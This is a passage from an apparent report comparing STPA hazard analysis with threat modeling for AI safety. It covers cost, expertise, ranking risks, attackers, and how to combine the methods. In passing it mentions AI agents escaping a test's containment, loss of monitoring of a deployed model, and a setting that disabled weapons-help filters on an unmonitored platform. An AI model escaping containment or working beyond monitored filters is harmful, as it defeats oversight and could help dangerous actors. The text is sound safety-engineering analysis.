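OpenAI's framework had a threshold for dangerous cyber abilities before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI could use it to recognize that its agents would be dangerous outside a test, but not that the test would fail to contain them. Meta's 2026 framework comes closer to identifying that kind of problem because it treats losing the ability to monitor a model in operation as an outcome to prevent, though it does not specify a particular test or setting.

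These cases are limited evidence. Once people know which control was missing, they can easily find its place in a control structure. An analyst working beforehand would have seen the same control among many others and might have judged it unimportant. The sample is also biased against threat modeling because it includes only incidents, so it leaves out cases where a developer tested for a dangerous ability and added safeguards that stopped an attacker.

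### Staff time and expertise

Published figures for the staff time STPA takes are modest, despite its reputation for being slow. *STPA for program management* (2025) reports the lowest figure, for an analysis of a programme that curates training materials on generative AI.

| What the analysts studied | Who did the STPA | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Training programme on generative AI | Two facilitators and the programme's owner | About 50 hours in total, over four months |
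| Nuclear plant safety system | Two students | Two weeks |
| Reliability of a Google service | Two engineers | Five months, part-time |
| US missile defence system | Two people unfamiliar with it | Five months |

Falzone and Treynor Sloss similarly put the work at "engineer-weeks" for each analysis of a complex Google system. Leveson goes further and claims that STPA takes orders of magnitude fewer resources than traditional techniques. Tetteh and colleagues also favour the method, but they regard its cost as the main obstacle to wider use. These writers may have different kinds of analysis in mind, since a short study of one danger takes much less work than a complete analysis that engineers keep up to date.

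Delays caused by the analysts' findings may be a bigger burden than the analysis itself. Leveson reports that in the missile defence case, two people found so many ways the system could launch by accident that deployment slipped by six months. The delay was probably worthwhile, but an AI company racing its competitors would be more concerned about a delay like that than about the two salaries.

Doing an STPA well also takes skill. Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn enough for a pilot within a few weeks. Thomas and Van Houdt believe a successful project needs an expert facilitator, who typically has years of experience leading large STPA projects. A company could start cheaply but might struggle to find someone who could tell whether its first analysis was any good.

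Even a talented team can get poor results from STPA. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes a government-funded project that applied STPA to an important information system over several years. The engineers were experienced and highly educated, but the project was not producing the expected outcomes. Auditors reviewed it against SAE J3307, a standard that defines the steps of an STPA and what each should produce, to help decide whether to continue, change course or pause. The audit happened partly by chance, after someone influential who knew STPA took an interest. A company without such a person might continue for years with an analysis that looked complete.

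Some engineers have responded by simplifying the method. *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of Google's Prodcast, discusses how to adapt "pure" STPA to make it more practical for commercial software. Simplifying it makes sense if engineers would otherwise do no analysis, but it could also remove the checks that make gaps visible.

### Likelihood, ranking and attackers

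STPA analysts do not estimate how likely a loss is. Leveson's reason is that she wants engineers to design safer systems rather than predict accidents. But this is a problem for a developer that can't fix everything at once. Suppose three loss scenarios all lead to the same deaths, with yearly probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Fixing the most likely one removes about 95% of the combined risk. The STPA would link all three to the same loss, and the developer couldn't tell from those links which one to fix first.

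The developer can still rank scenarios by how bad the loss would be. Mylius suggests examining only the unsafe control actions that could cause the losses stakeholders care about most. This keeps the work manageable, but the developer must first model the controls in detail, and ranking by severity does not help prioritize among scenarios that all end in catastrophe.

Threat modelers deal with severity much earlier, by excluding harms below a certain scale. SaferAI's researchers have also tried to put probabilities on the steps of an attack. How much this helps depends on the quality of the numbers, and their human and AI estimators could disagree widely. Mylius argues that qualitative judgment may be better for severe risks with little data. An expert who cannot give a reliable probability may still be able to say that one scenario is much more plausible than another.

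Ranking hazards early can also be dangerous, because a serious hazard may look minor before anyone considers what it could lead to. In the Black Hawk case, the lost altitude readings may have seemed a marginal hazard until someone considered a crew who wrongly believed they were flying level. An AI developer could likewise set aside an administrative setting as minor before asking what it controls.

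Attackers are harder to analyze with STPA. Leveson's approach is to complete the safety analysis and then add scenarios for deliberate actions. This works for finding commands that an intruder could misuse. But attackers can change their plans in response to a new safeguard while the company's control structure stays the same, so the analysts would see nothing in the diagram that gave them a reason to look again. Threat modelers can more easily notice such changes because they study the attackers themselves.

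The other main advantage of threat modeling is that it produces tests a developer can run. For example, a scenario about a beginner who needs laboratory guidance leads to a study of how much the model helps beginners, and the result can change a decision before release. An STPA of the release board would help ensure that the board saw this result, but someone would still have to decide what to test.

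### Combining the methods

Mylius proposes using each method to supply what the other lacks. Threat models would define the scope of the STPA and provide its hazards. Analysts would learn from model evaluations what an AI system can do, which affects what the people controlling it need to know. Threat modelers would then use the loss scenarios from the STPA to revise their models, add risk domains or decide that a new capability threshold is necessary.

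Anthropic's contractor gap can illustrate the cycle. The hazard, taken from a threat model, is that the AI model gives substantial weapons help to the wrong people. The STPA analyst traces that hazard to a loss scenario in which a setting disables the filters on a platform nobody monitors. The threat modeler then works out who could get access to that platform, how much difference unfiltered help would make to them, and how urgently the company should act. A further test could check what help the AI model would give those people without the filters.

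Aviation provides a precedent for using STPA alongside an established process. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) presents AIR6913, a document for companies that already follow the usual standards for assessing and developing civil aircraft. It treats STPA as a "supplemental lens" that can help them write a fuller set of safety requirements. The companies keep their existing assessments, so they don't have to prove that STPA can do everything the older methods do.

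But the aviation companies can add STPA to a mature safety assessment, whereas AI developers would be adding it to a practice that is still developing. If threat modelers supply all the hazards, any they overlook will also be missing when the STPA begins. The analysts may come across a missing hazard later while examining a command, but they would not be looking for it. A developer could reduce this problem by asking the STPA team to derive its own hazards from the losses before reading the threat models. The two teams could then compare their lists and investigate each hazard that only one of them found.
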